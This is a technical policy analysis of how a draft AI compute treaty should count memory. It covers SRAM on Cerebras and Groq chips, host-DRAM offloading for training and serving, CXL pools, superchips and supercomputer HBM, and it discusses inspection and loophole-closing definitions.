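Cerebras announced its latest system, the CS-4, in August 2026. It contains three WSE-3 Turbo wafers. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that these are existing WSE-3 wafers running at twice the clock speed. Bandwidth per wafer rises from 21 to 43.2 PB/s, while capacity stays at 44 GB.

凤凰网科技 reports that Cerebras's CS-4 generated more than 4,400 tokens a second for one user of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Cerebras says this is up to 30 times faster than GPUs, but The Next Web notes that the comparison uses one model and unnamed GPU systems. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect nearly 4,000 tokens a second on frontier models, compared with a realistic 100 on Blackwell GPUs. Customers may get lower speeds. OpenAI promises 750 tokens a second for its "Ultrafast"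 mode, which runs on Cerebras, according to 财联社's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026).

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired many of its staff in December 2025 in a $20 billion deal. The LPX was in full production by August 2026. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* names Nebius as the first AI cloud company to buy it. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,401 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with 100,000 tokens of context. An H100 running the same model with 8-bit weights could generate at most 108 tokens a second, even in a short conversation.

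### Half an H100 or six thousand

A WSE-3 has 55% of an H100's memory capacity (44 GB against 80 GB) and about 6,270 times its bandwidth (21,000 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s). The table gives the same comparison for the other products and also lists arithmetic speed.

| Device | SRAM (GB) | H100s by capacity | H100s by bandwidth | H100s by arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3 | 44 | 0.55 | 6,270 | 13 to 16 |
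| WSE-3 Turbo | 44 | 0.55 | 12,900 | 25 to 32 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 | 0.006 | 45 | 0.6 |
| LPX rack (256 LPUs) | 128 | 1.6 | 11,900 | 159 |

The capacity figure correctly shows how large a model fits, but not how fast it runs. Two H100s have more memory than three WSE-3 wafers, but they could not come close to the wafers' speed on a model that fits in either.

The bandwidth figure is misleading in the other direction, because a wafer cannot use most of its bandwidth. GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token. Even at 16 bits per parameter, a WSE-3 Turbo has enough bandwidth to read them in less than a quarter of a microsecond, but the measured time per token is about 227 microseconds. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent moving activations between cores and wafers and waiting for each layer to finish before the next can start.

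Serving more users at once would not use the spare bandwidth either. A WSE-3 can perform 0.74 operations for each byte it can read from memory, compared with 295 for an H100. Decoding with 16-bit weights needs about one operation per byte, even for a single user, so the wafer reaches its arithmetic limit before its bandwidth limit. Arithmetic speed is therefore the best of the three measures of how much total work a wafer can do, though it too is a poor guide to the speed of one conversation.

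The arithmetic figures are ranges because the sources differ. Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOPS for the WSE-3 (1 PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second). That figure is for calculations in which most of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. Xie, Nanos and Kan divide it by eight to get 15.6 PFLOPS of "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip skips nothing. The Next Web gives 25 PFLOPS dense for the Turbo, which implies 12.5 for the WSE-3. The US measure of TPP uses dense speed, and a treaty should specify dense speed too. On the advertised figure, one WSE-3 would count as 126 H100s.

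### What it takes to hold a large model

Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, has about 3 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights take 1,500 GB, or about 16 GB for each of its 93 layers. Chieng calculates that Cerebras would need 59 wafers for the model. In 69 of the layers, attention keeps only a small, fixed amount of data per request, so two layers fit on a wafer and the 69 take 35 wafers. The other 24 layers need room for a KV cache and take one wafer each.

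| Device | Fewest that hold the weights | Their combined arithmetic speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 19 | 19 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 3,000 (12 racks) | about 1,870 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 35, or 59 in Chieng's layout | about 890, or 1,490 |

The WSE-3 Turbo row uses the lower of the two arithmetic figures. None of the minimum counts leaves much room for KV cache.

Chieng's 59 wafers would fill 20 CS-4 racks. The racks would draw 125 to 135 kilowatts each, or 2.5 to 2.7 megawatts in total, while 19 H100s draw about 13 kilowatts. The wafers would serve far more users, but a small version of the system could not hold a model this size. Splitting the model also slows it down, because each hop between wafers takes at least 2 microseconds. The 59 hops alone would limit one conversation to about 8,500 tokens a second.

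The same gap appears in prices. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a million-token context, would need at least about 20 wafer systems, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Those 40 systems would cost more than $20 million. In May, Xie and colleagues calculated that the price of 24 of the older Cerebras systems would buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The wafers would have about 1.1 TB of SRAM, and the racks 100 TB of HBM.

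High prices have not kept frontier models off these chips. In May, Xie and colleagues thought Cerebras could economically serve only fairly small models. By August, OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers, as they reported in their article on the CS-4.

### Mostly for serving, sometimes for training

Cerebras originally sold the WSE-3 as a training chip. Cerebras (2024) announced it with 1.5 TB to 1.2 PB of external memory and said it could train models of up to 24 trillion parameters. The external memory holds the weights and optimizer data, and the weights pass through the wafer one layer at a time.

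The slow connection that rules out streaming weights during decoding matters much less in training, because each pass processes many more tokens. Sending Llama 3 70B's weights to a WSE-3 takes 0.9 seconds, while a training step on a million tokens needs at least 27 seconds of arithmetic at the chip's full dense speed. The chip would spend most of its time calculating even if it had to receive the weights twice and send back the gradients.

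If a cap counted only a wafer's SRAM, the count would therefore be almost useless for judging which models the wafer could train. At 16 bytes per parameter, 44 GB holds the training state of 2.75 billion parameters. The largest external memory that Cerebras offered could hold 27,000 times as much.

Today's chips of this kind are mainly for serving models. 财联社 notes that chips like Groq's handle the decoding stage, while GPUs can train and serve models and adapt to new kinds of model. LPUs and wafer-scale chips could still generate answers for reinforcement learning. But total output often matters more than delay in that work, and ServeTheHome reports that GPUs remain more efficient in such cases.

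### Why SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. The six transistors have to be closely matched in strength, or the cell may lose its bit when the processor reads it. Smaller transistors vary more, so shrinking the cell produces more faulty bits. Chipmakers have packed logic more tightly by building each transistor from fewer fins, the raised strips of silicon that carry its current. The densest SRAM cells couldn't be shrunk this way because they already used the minimum number of fins.

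Cerebras's products show the effect. According to AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*, moving from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process raised capacity from 18 to 40 GB. Moving to 5 nanometres then added only 4 GB. Xie and colleagues report in their May article that SRAM cells did not shrink at all between TSMC's 5-nanometre process and the most common version of its 3-nanometre process, and they expect no improvement at 2 nanometres or beyond.

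SRAM already takes up half of the wafer. Filling the other half would raise capacity to only about 88 GB and leave no room for arithmetic circuits. A single HBM3E stack holds 36 GB on roughly 1/400 of the wafer's area.

The remaining way to add capacity is to stack memory on the processor. Nvidia plans to bond extra SRAM dies to a later Groq chip, the LP40. Cerebras intends to put DRAM on top of its wafer in the CS-6 and reduce the SRAM to make room for more arithmetic circuits, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A definition should cover SRAM on any die bonded to the processor, or the LP40's extra memory might not count. The clause on bonded DRAM would already cover the CS-6's DRAM.

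Until such products arrive, a limit on gigabytes of SRAM should become outdated slowly. A limit on SRAM bandwidth would become outdated quickly, since Cerebras doubled bandwidth without changing the chip.

### Leaving SRAM to the arithmetic limit

The simplest choice is to leave SRAM out and rely on a separate limit on arithmetic speed. This works well for the chips now on sale, because their owners would reach the arithmetic limit long before the memory limit even if SRAM counted. The draft treaty's limits of 1,280 GB and 16 H100-equivalents allow 80 GB per H100-equivalent, while a WSE-3 has about 3 GB of SRAM per H100-equivalent and a Groq 3 LPU has 0.8 GB.

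The arithmetic limit would let an owner keep one WSE-3 outside a monitored facility, but not two WSE-3s or a single WSE-3 Turbo. It would also allow 25 LPUs, which hold 12.5 GB in total. If only the memory limit applied and SRAM counted like HBM, the owner could keep 29 WSE-3s or 2,560 LPUs. The one permitted WSE-3 could hold at most 88 billion parameters at four bits each, compared with 2.56 trillion for sixteen H100s. The arithmetic limit therefore restricts model size much more on SRAM systems than on GPUs.

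Leaving SRAM out is a serious mistake in a treaty that caps only memory. OpenAI's 750 megawatts could power roughly 17,000 WSE-3 Turbo wafers, if the wafers used all of it. Those wafers would have the arithmetic speed of about 440,000 H100s, but would add nothing to the treaty's memory count if SRAM were excluded.

A designer could also exploit the omission with a chip that has a great deal of SRAM and very little arithmetic. If 1% of a wafer's area went to arithmetic and the rest to SRAM, each wafer would hold about 87 GB and count as a third of an H100. An owner could then keep 50 of them, with nearly 4,400 GB in total. The danger is not urgent, because HBM would be a far cheaper way to cheat. Xie and colleagues estimated in May that the parts of one Cerebras system cost about $450,000, and at that price 50 would cost over $22 million.

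The US measure of total DRAM bandwidth also excludes SRAM by definition, but in this case the omission already matters. A Groq 3 LPU has a TPP of about 9,840 and relies on SRAM for fast reads. It would probably pass both the TPP and DRAM bandwidth tests for case-by-case export review, although its SRAM bandwidth is 23 times the limit on DRAM bandwidth.

### Counting SRAM without counting every cache

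Every modern processor has some SRAM, called cache, for data likely to be needed again. An H100's main cache is 50 MB. A treaty that counted SRAM only above a set amount per chip could not separate caches from the memory in SRAM systems. AMD's EPYC 9684X, a 2023 server processor, has 1,152 MB of cache, more than twice the SRAM in a Groq 3 LPU. The first Groq chip had only 230 MB. A threshold of 1 GB would cover the AMD processor and Cerebras's wafers but miss every LPU.

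A threshold for the whole cluster works better. The main caches of sixteen H100s total 0.8 GB, or 0.06% of the 1,280 GB limit, so ignoring them does no harm. A clause could read, "SRAM on accelerators counts gigabyte for gigabyte, unless the cluster has less than 10 GB of it in total." One wafer or 20 LPUs would reach 10 GB. A cluster would need 200 H100s to reach 10 GB with their main caches, and it would already be far over the arithmetic limit.

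Some drafters may prefer to convert SRAM into HBM at a fixed rate to reflect its speed, but the rate is hard to choose. Matching arithmetic speed would require counting 1 GB of SRAM as about 29 GB of HBM on a WSE-3, at least 46 GB on a WSE-3 Turbo and 100 GB on an LPU. Matching bandwidth would require counting it as about 11,400 GB on a WSE-3. At that rate, an ordinary H100's cache would count as 570 GB, seven times its HBM.

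Caches need an exemption even at a modest rate. At 30 to 1, a cluster of sixteen H100s that is exactly at the limit would exceed it, because its caches would count as an extra 24 GB.

A treaty that also limits dense arithmetic speed should rely mainly on that limit and, as a backstop, count each gigabyte of SRAM as one gigabyte of memory. The backstop would not affect current products, but it would cover a wafer with very little arithmetic capacity. In a treaty that caps only memory, counting each gigabyte of SRAM as about 30 GB, with the same 10 GB exemption, would be crude but much better than nothing. At that rate, one WSE-3 would count as 1,320 GB, just over the limit.

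### What an inspector could check

SRAM capacity is easier to verify than graphics memory capacity, because no workshop can add SRAM to a finished die. An inspector can identify the model, count the devices and multiply by the capacity in the manufacturer's specification. Cerebras's wafers are 21.5 cm on a side, and each sits in its own removable unit. LPUs come eight to a tray and 32 trays to a rack.

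Arithmetic speed is harder to check by eye, because a WSE-3 and a WSE-3 Turbo are the same silicon, yet their difference in speed determines whether a single wafer exceeds the draft treaty's limit. They can be distinguished by power draw, since a WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts and a CS-4 uses more than 40 per wafer. ServeTheHome reports that each CS-4 unit has its own energy meter, but an owner could lower the reading by running the wafer slowly during a visit. The inspector should therefore record how much power the supplies and cooling can support, as well as the meter reading.

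Governments could also count these chips at the factory, at TSMC for Cerebras and Samsung for Groq, though tracking the three HBM makers' memory output would miss them. Xie and colleagues report in their May article that nearly every wafer TSMC delivers to Cerebras is good enough for a finished server, so TSMC's shipments should closely match the number of systems Cerebras builds. Each batch also needs its own set of masks, the patterns that print the circuits, to route around defects, so inspectors could compare TSMC's mask orders with its deliveries.

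## Server memory and shared memory pools used for offloading

Nvidia's LPX racks and Cerebras's wafer systems come with far more DDR5 than SRAM, because some data can wait in slow memory until the processor needs it. GPU servers can work the same way. In *TRANSIT*, Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) used servers that each had eight H100s and 2 TB of host DRAM, more than three times the 640 GB of HBM on the GPUs.

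How much host DRAM a cap should count depends on how much a developer gains from offloading and how much offloading slows the work. Excluding host DRAM would leave out most of the memory in such a server, but counting it in full would give very slow memory the same weight as HBM.

### How training software uses server memory

Offloading for large language models grew out of ZeRO, a method of splitting the training state among GPUs that Rajbhandari and colleagues published in 2020. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) moved most of that state out of the GPUs. ZeRO-Infinity, also from 2021, extended the method to flash drives.

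A training step under ZeRO-Offload goes as follows:

1. The GPU, which holds the 16-bit weights, runs a batch of text through the model and then works backwards to compute the gradients.
2. It sends the gradients to host DRAM in small groups while it is still computing the rest.
3. The CPU uses the gradients to update the 32-bit master weights and Adam's two averages, which stay in host DRAM throughout.
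4. The CPU sends the new weights back to the GPU as 16-bit numbers.

This division suits the two processors. The work in the first step grows with both model size and the amount of text in the batch, so it would be too slow on a CPU. The update touches each parameter once per training step, however much text the batch contains. Only 4 bytes per parameter cross the link in each training step: 2 for the gradient and 2 for the new weight. Ren and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model this way on a single V100, an older Nvidia GPU with 32 GB of memory. Without offloading, the largest model that fitted had 1.4 billion parameters.

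### From 80 billion parameters to 320 billion

Of the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the master weights and Adam's averages account for 12. If those 12 bytes are in host DRAM, the accelerators have to hold only the other 4:

- without offloading, 1,280 GB ÷ 16 bytes = 80 billion parameters
- with offloading, 1,280 GB ÷ 4 bytes = 320 billion parameters

The offloaded part takes 3,840 GB. Two of the servers Kim and colleagues used have about 4,000 GB of host DRAM in total, so an owner with sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's limit, might not need to buy more memory. Keeping the gradients in host DRAM too, as ZeRO-Offload does, leaves 2 bytes per parameter on the accelerators. The same 1,280 GB of accelerator memory can then hold 640 billion parameters, with another 8,960 GB of data in host DRAM.

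*SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain in experiments on Nvidia's GH200, a "superchip" that joins an H100-class GPU to a Grace CPU. On sixteen GH200s, offloading raised the size of the largest trainable model from about 45 billion parameters to 200 billion, a factor of 4.4.

The weights can also be stored off the accelerator. *MegaTrain* describes a system that sends them to the GPU one layer at a time and discards each layer after use. It trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one H200 with 1.5 TB of host DRAM, although the largest was a mixture-of-experts model, which needs relatively little arithmetic. *Horizon-LM* (2026) describes a similar design in which GPU memory has to fit only the model's widest layer, and a 100-billion-parameter model needs at least 1.2 TB of host DRAM. With this method, accelerator memory no longer determines how large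 a model can be.

These sums leave out activations, which can take more memory than everything else. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion parameters, needed about 4.3 TB of GPU memory, or about 39 bytes per parameter, in one configuration that Kim and colleagues tested, even though the software recomputed many activations instead of storing them. A real training run in 1,280 GB would therefore be limited to well under 320 billion parameters.

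Activations are also harder to offload, because the GPU produces them continuously and needs them back within the same step. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a failed attempt. Eight GPUs offloading together would have sent about 3 TB/s to host memory, more than the DDR5 in a two-processor server can handle. A faster link to the GPUs would not have removed that limit. A cap on accelerator memory therefore still restricts how much text a machine can train on at once, even when it barely restricts the number of parameters.

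### How much speed training loses

Data in host DRAM reaches the GPU over a link much slower than HBM. The table below uses Janapa Reddi's figure for HBM and Lian and colleagues' figure for NVLink-C2C, the CPU–GPU link in the GH200. The PCIe and flash figures are from *MegaTrain*, and the CXL and network figures are measurements from *Composable CXL Memory as a Kubernetes-Native Shared Memory for LLM Serving* (2026). The last column gives the maximum speed for one user of Llama 3 70B at four bits per parameter if all the weights had to cross the link for every token.

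| Path to the GPU | Bandwidth in one direction (GB/s) | H100 HBM is faster by | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on an H100 | 3,350 | – | 96 |
| NVLink-C2C | 450 | 7 times | 13 |
| PCIe Gen5 | 64 | 52 times | 1.8 |
| PCIe Gen4 | 32 | 105 times | 0.9 |
| CXL memory appliance | 27 to 28.5 | about 120 times | 0.8 |
| Network link to another server | 12 | about 270 times | 0.4 |
| Flash drive | 5 to 14 | 240 to 670 times | 0.1 to 0.4 |

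Offloading can be practical despite these ratios, because training needs the offloaded data only once per step. For example, when the 320-billion-parameter model trains on sixteen H100s with a million tokens per step, the gradients and the new weights come to 640 GB each. Sixteen PCIe Gen5 links can carry that much in about 0.6 seconds each way. The CPUs also have to read and write about 28 bytes per parameter to update the weights. At the 200 GB/s per server that *MegaTrain* gives for host DRAM, this takes two servers about 22 seconds. The GPUs' own arithmetic takes about six minutes at a third of their theoretical speed. Offloading would therefore add less than 7% to the step, even if the GPUs sat idle during the transfers and the update. With only 100,000 tokens per step, it would add about 65%.

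Early offloading software lost more than this. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that ZeRO-Offload kept a GPU busy only 63% of the time when training GPT-2, compared with more than 80% without offloading. Lian and colleagues found that the GPU was idle for 40% to 50% of each step on the GH200. The GPU has to wait for the CPU to finish its update, and the CPU has to wait for the last gradients.

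Software that moves data to the GPU on demand also keeps evicting data it will soon need again. Kim and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model that exceeded the GPU's memory by 15.5 GB, and the software moved 221 GB per step. When they cut the number of H100s training Llama 3 70B from 24 to 16, existing methods lost up to 38% of their speed per GPU.

The best recent systems have removed most of the slowdown from offloading. Kim and colleagues' system, TRANSIT, leaves data in host DRAM if the GPU uses it only once per step, and lets the GPU read it there without first copying it to HBM. It trained models on up to 50% fewer GPUs while keeping more than 90% of the speed per GPU. With 17% to 33% fewer GPUs, Llama 3 70B trained 3% to 4% faster per GPU than without offloading, because the GPUs exchanged less data with one another.

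On one GH200, Lian and colleagues' system was up to 67% faster than ordinary training on the GPU alone. The CPU updated some parameters while the GPU was still working on others, and the freed HBM made room for larger batches. *LACCO* (2026), which describes a method for training over slow networks, reports a loss of only 0.3% from offloading optimizer state, although the model had just 0.5 billion parameters.

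A memory limit therefore does little to limit the size of model that someone can train. Offloading doesn't make the chips calculate faster, though, so sixteen H100s running at a third of their theoretical speed would need about six years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft treaty's ban begins. Adapting a finished model takes far less computation. At the 250 trillion operations a second that MegaTrain sustained on a 32-billion-parameter model, one GPU could train a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens in about two days.

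### Serving models from slower memory

An operator serving a model can offload the KV cache, the weights or both.

The KV cache of a paused conversation is the easiest data to offload. The server copies the cache to host DRAM and gives the GPU memory to another user. When the first user returns, the server copies the cache back instead of processing the whole conversation again. *EfficientAgent* (Shao, Chen et al., 2026) tested this with coding agents, which resend their entire conversation every time they use a tool. In the paper's recordings, the model had already processed 98% of each agent's prompt tokens on the previous turn.

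On eight H20s, the agents took 212 minutes without a cache in host DRAM and 128 minutes with a cache of about 21 GB per GPU. With only about 5 GB per GPU, they took 209 minutes, because other agents' data usually replaced an agent's cached data before that agent needed it again. The required cache size grows with the number of agents and the length of their conversations. Shao and colleagues estimate that 128 agents with 128,000 tokens each would need about 409 GB per GPU, more than four times the HBM on an H20.

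On the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, the same method made every run take 8% to 87% longer. An H800 has the same PCIe link as an H20 but nearly seven times the arithmetic speed, so it can often recompute a conversation's cache faster than it can fetch it. Host DRAM is therefore most valuable to owners of chips with slow arithmetic, like the H20.

Offloading weights slows inference much more. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran two mixture-of-experts models too large for the 96 GB of HBM on a GH200. The larger one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has about 406 GB of weights, and 91% of them had to stay in the CPU's memory. Compared with the speeds expected if the weights had fitted in HBM, the models took 7 to 19 times as long and produced 4% to 22% as many tokens per second. Their answers were about as good as on a server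 with enough HBM.

Offloading only the experts that a model rarely uses works poorly for a busy service, because different users' tokens need different experts. Yang and Armour estimate that each decoding step used 27% to 97% of all the experts when between 14 and 131 requests were in progress.

Offloading works better for a single user. Kimi K2 reads about 16 GB of weights per token at four bits per parameter, so it could generate at most 4 tokens a second over PCIe Gen5 and 28 over NVLink-C2C. At 28 tokens a second, a user could read the output comfortably as it appears. A cap that ignores host DRAM would therefore prevent a small machine from serving a large model to many people, but not from running it for one user willing to wait.

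### Shared pools over CXL

Host DRAM normally belongs to one server, while several servers can share a memory pool. Many existing pools use a networking method called remote direct memory access (RDMA). *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) explains that the CPU has to copy the GPU's data into a buffer in host DRAM before sending it over the network. With 64-byte messages, RDMA often reaches less than a quarter of its peak speed.

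CXL lets a processor read a shared memory pool with ordinary memory instructions. *Composable CXL Memory as a Kubernetes-Native Shared Memory for LLM Serving* reports that a CXL appliance took about 0.5 microseconds to respond, compared with 0.11 for local DRAM and 1.13 for the network. The appliance's bandwidth was about a fifth of local DRAM's 134 GB/s and a little more than twice the network's.

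In AI, these pools mainly store KV caches so that any server can continue a conversation. *Beluga* (2025) describes a pool that GPU servers reach through CXL switches, with up to 4.79 times the throughput of a leading RDMA-based system. Engram, a design in which a language model looks up some information in large tables, could also use a pool because each lookup reads little data.

Using flash in a memory pool can make the pool cheaper but its speed less consistent. *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (2026) tested a commercial CXL device that puts 256 GB of DRAM in front of flash storage. Bandwidth fell sharply once the KV caches filled the DRAM.

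It is hard to tell how widely companies used CXL pools for AI in 2026, because there is no reliable public count of pools in commercial service. Samsung and Micron make the modules, but the systems above are research projects. The clearest production example is Huawei's CloudMatrix384, described by Yao and colleagues, in which 384 Ascend accelerators and 192 CPUs can share memory over Huawei's own Unified Bus rather than CXL. A treaty that mentioned only CXL would not cover it, so the definition should include any memory that several machines can share.

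A shared pool also makes it harder to decide which cluster its memory should count toward. Software assigns parts of the pool to different servers, so an owner could reassign memory to another cluster just before an inspection. Counting the whole pool toward every cluster that can reach it would be safer, though a national total should include it only once.

### CPU memory that the GPU can read directly

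The GH200 makes accelerator memory harder to distinguish from host DRAM. Its GPU has 96 GB of HBM at about 4,000 GB/s and can also address up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X attached to the Grace CPU. *MegaTrain* reports a bandwidth of 384 to 512 GB/s for the LPDDR5X, close to what NVLink-C2C, the link between the CPU and GPU, can carry in one direction. The GPU can therefore use nearly all of the CPU memory's bandwidth, but over PCIe it could use less than half.

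With a 1,280 GB limit, an owner could keep thirteen GH200s if only HBM counts, but two if their LPDDR5X counts too.

Counting this memory would be consistent with the treatment of LPDDR accelerators. Intel's largest Crescent Island card also has 480 GB of LPDDR5X, with a reported bandwidth of 684 GB/s. It would be odd to count that memory on a card but ignore almost equally fast memory just because the GPU reaches it through a CPU.

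### What notes 1.a and 1.b settle

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, which limits a chip's total DRAM bandwidth, already addresses memory that a chip reaches indirectly. Note 1.a excludes the bandwidth of DRAM reached remotely over an interconnect, but only if the chip's "interconnect bandwidth" includes it. Under note 1.b, all other bandwidth between the chip and DRAM counts, wherever the DRAM is and however the chip reaches it.

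Note 2 defines interconnect bandwidth as the combined two-way speed of all the chip's inputs and outputs, including links such as PCIe. It leaves out links to other chips in the same package. Together, the notes give these results:

- **Host DRAM behind PCIe** adds nothing to total DRAM bandwidth, because the PCIe link already counts as interconnect.
- **A CXL pool** also adds nothing if the GPU reaches it over PCIe or through a CXL port of its own.
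- **The CPU memory in a superchip** depends on the packaging. If the CPU and GPU share a package, the link between them is not interconnect, so the memory's bandwidth counts. If they are separate packages on one board, the link is interconnect and the memory's bandwidth does not count.

Lian and colleagues describe the GH200 as a single package, but someone could also describe it as two packaged chips on one board. For a bandwidth limit, the difference would matter only for a chip close to the limit. The GH200 has about 4,500 GB/s if the CPU memory counts and 4,000 if it does not, both below the US limit of 6,500. A GPU with the 6,000 GB/s of AMD's MI325X would exceed the limit, at 6,512, if it shared a package with a CPU like Grace.

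A bandwidth cap should count every path to DRAM once, as either memory or interconnect, as the notes do. It should also limit interconnect bandwidth, which the January rule requires applicants to report but does not cap. Under that rule, a designer could put fast DRAM in a separate box and connect it through an external link to keep its bandwidth out of the DRAM total. A limit on the sum of DRAM and interconnect bandwidth would prevent this. The thresholds that Intel reportedly passed on to customers in April 2025 included such a limit, at 1,700 GB/s.

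The notes are much less useful for a capacity cap because they cover only bandwidth. A drafter could count the gigabytes of all DRAM whose bandwidth the rule includes. That works well for HBM and graphics memory, but host DRAM behind PCIe would count as zero, even if it held three-quarters of the training state. The GH200's CPU memory supplies about 11% of its total DRAM bandwidth but 83% of its capacity, so the superchip would count as either 576 GB or 96 GB, depending on how "package" is interpreted. A capacity cap should name this kind of memory explicitly to avoid that ambiguity.

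### Memory added after an inspection

If a cap counts host DRAM, an owner can change the total by swapping modules after the inspector leaves. A server with 32 slots holds 2,048 GB with 64 GB modules and 8,192 GB with 256 GB modules. At *MegaTrain*'s estimate of $5 to $12 per gigabyte, the 3,840 GB needed for the 320-billion-parameter model would cost about $19,000 to $46,000, less than a tenth of the price of sixteen H100s.

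**Installed memory** is what the machine contains on the day of the inspection. It is the most accurate figure and the fairest to an owner who never fills the slots. But an owner could remove modules beforehand or add them afterwards. Inspectors could seal the servers or make surprise visits, but technicians need to open servers to replace failed parts, so seals would often be broken for innocent reasons.

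**Maximum supported memory** is the most that the CPUs and circuit boards can use. An inspector can look it up from the model numbers, and an owner cannot change it by swapping modules. But it can be far too high, since the server above would count as 8,192 GB even with a quarter of that installed. The figure could also rise without any change to the machine if manufacturers released larger modules that the server could use. A treaty could avoid this by fixing a list of module sizes and updating it once a year. The maximum is harder to define for a CXL pool because an owner can attach more boxes to a switch.

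**The speed of the link** between the accelerator and the other memory does not depend on how much memory the owner installs, and an inspector can work out its maximum from the hardware. Link speed also predicts how useful the memory will be for serving, where data may have to cross the link for every token. It is a poor guide to how useful the memory will be for training, which can keep optimizer state behind a slow link with little loss of performance.

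The most practical rule would use link speed to decide which memory counts, and maximum supported capacity to decide how much. It could read: "Memory that an accelerator reaches through another processor, a switch or a network counts if the accelerator can read it at more than 200 GB/s. It counts at the largest capacity that the machine supports." At that threshold, the GH200's CPU memory would count, but host DRAM behind PCIe Gen5 (64 GB/s) or Gen6 (128 GB/s) would not. Gen7 would probably exceed 200 GB/s if speeds double again, so the threshold would need a scheduled review.

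Counting the maximum memory capacity matters for superchips too, because SOCAMM2 modules make low-power memory replaceable. An owner could pass an inspection with small modules and install larger ones later.

This rule would still let someone train a 320-billion-parameter model with ordinary host DRAM. Keeping the limit at 80 billion parameters would require either counting all host DRAM, with the inspection problems above, or cutting the accelerator limit from 1,280 GB to 320 GB, the memory of only four H100s. Even under the lower limit, software that also keeps the weights in host DRAM could train models larger than 80 billion parameters. A treaty meant to limit training should do so through its arithmetic limit.

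## Supercomputers and ordinary servers caught by the definition

A cap that counts server memory would cover many machines that have nothing to do with AI. Even a cap that counts only HBM would cover some, because the largest scientific supercomputers also use HBM. Some of those supercomputers could train large AI models quickly, while others would do it slowly and at great expense.

### HBM in scientific supercomputers

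Scientific supercomputers simulate things such as weather, new materials and nuclear weapons. The TOP500 list ranks them twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than AI needs. China's LineShine kept first place in November 2026, ahead of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora in the United States and JUPITER Booster in Germany, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

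El Capitan belongs to an American nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 46,080 AMD MI300A processors in it, each of which combines a CPU and a GPU with 128 GB of HBM. The nodes have no other main memory, so the total is:

46,080 × 128 GB = 5,898,240 GB, or about 5.9 PB

Judged by its memory, the supercomputer El Capitan looks just like an AI data centre. It has as much HBM as 73,728 H100s, which is 4,608 times the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB. Each of its MI300A chips can read its entire memory about 41 times a second, compared with 42 for an H100.

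The laboratory gives the total as 5,760 TiB, which raises a small problem with units. Memory makers use "GB" to mean 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a billion. If a treaty's gigabyte were exactly a billion bytes, sixteen H100s would hold 1,374 GB and exceed a limit that the drafters meant them to meet exactly. The treaty should define a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.

Aurora, near Chicago, has even more HBM, in two kinds of processor. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview* lists 21,248 Intel CPUs with 64 GB of HBM each, and 63,744 GPUs. At 128 GB per GPU, the sum is:

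21,248 × 64 GB + 63,744 × 128 GB = 9,519,104 GB, or about 9.5 PB

DOE Leadership Computing gives nearly the same split, with 1.3 PB on the CPUs and 8.1 PB on the GPUs.

The table compares six machines. *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) gives the node count for Frontier, *CerebroSim* (2026) gives the count for LineShine, and Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) gives the count for Japan's Fugaku. The power figures are from TOP500 (2026). Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe CNIS, a Chinese machine, in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*.

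| Machine | Main processors | HBM (PB) | H100s by HBM capacity | H100s by arithmetic speed | Kilowatts per H100 of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Combined CPU and GPU | 5.9 | 73,700 | 18,500 | 1.6 |
| Frontier | GPUs | 5.0 | 63,100 | at least 11,500 | at most 2.1 |
| Aurora | GPUs, and CPUs with HBM | 9.5 | 119,000 | at least 11,700 | at most 3.3 |
| CNIS | GPU-like accelerators | 2.9 | 36,000 | 21,400 | unpublished |
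| LineShine | CPUs with HBM | 1.5 | 18,100 | 11,100 | 3.8 |
| Fugaku | CPUs with HBM | 5.1 | 63,600 | 2,200 | 13.8 |

The arithmetic figures for El Capitan, CNIS and LineShine are theoretical 16-bit speeds. Those for Frontier and Aurora are minimums because they use scores on a benchmark that runs mostly in low precision. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports those scores. Fugaku's figure is its 64-bit speed converted with the TPP formula.

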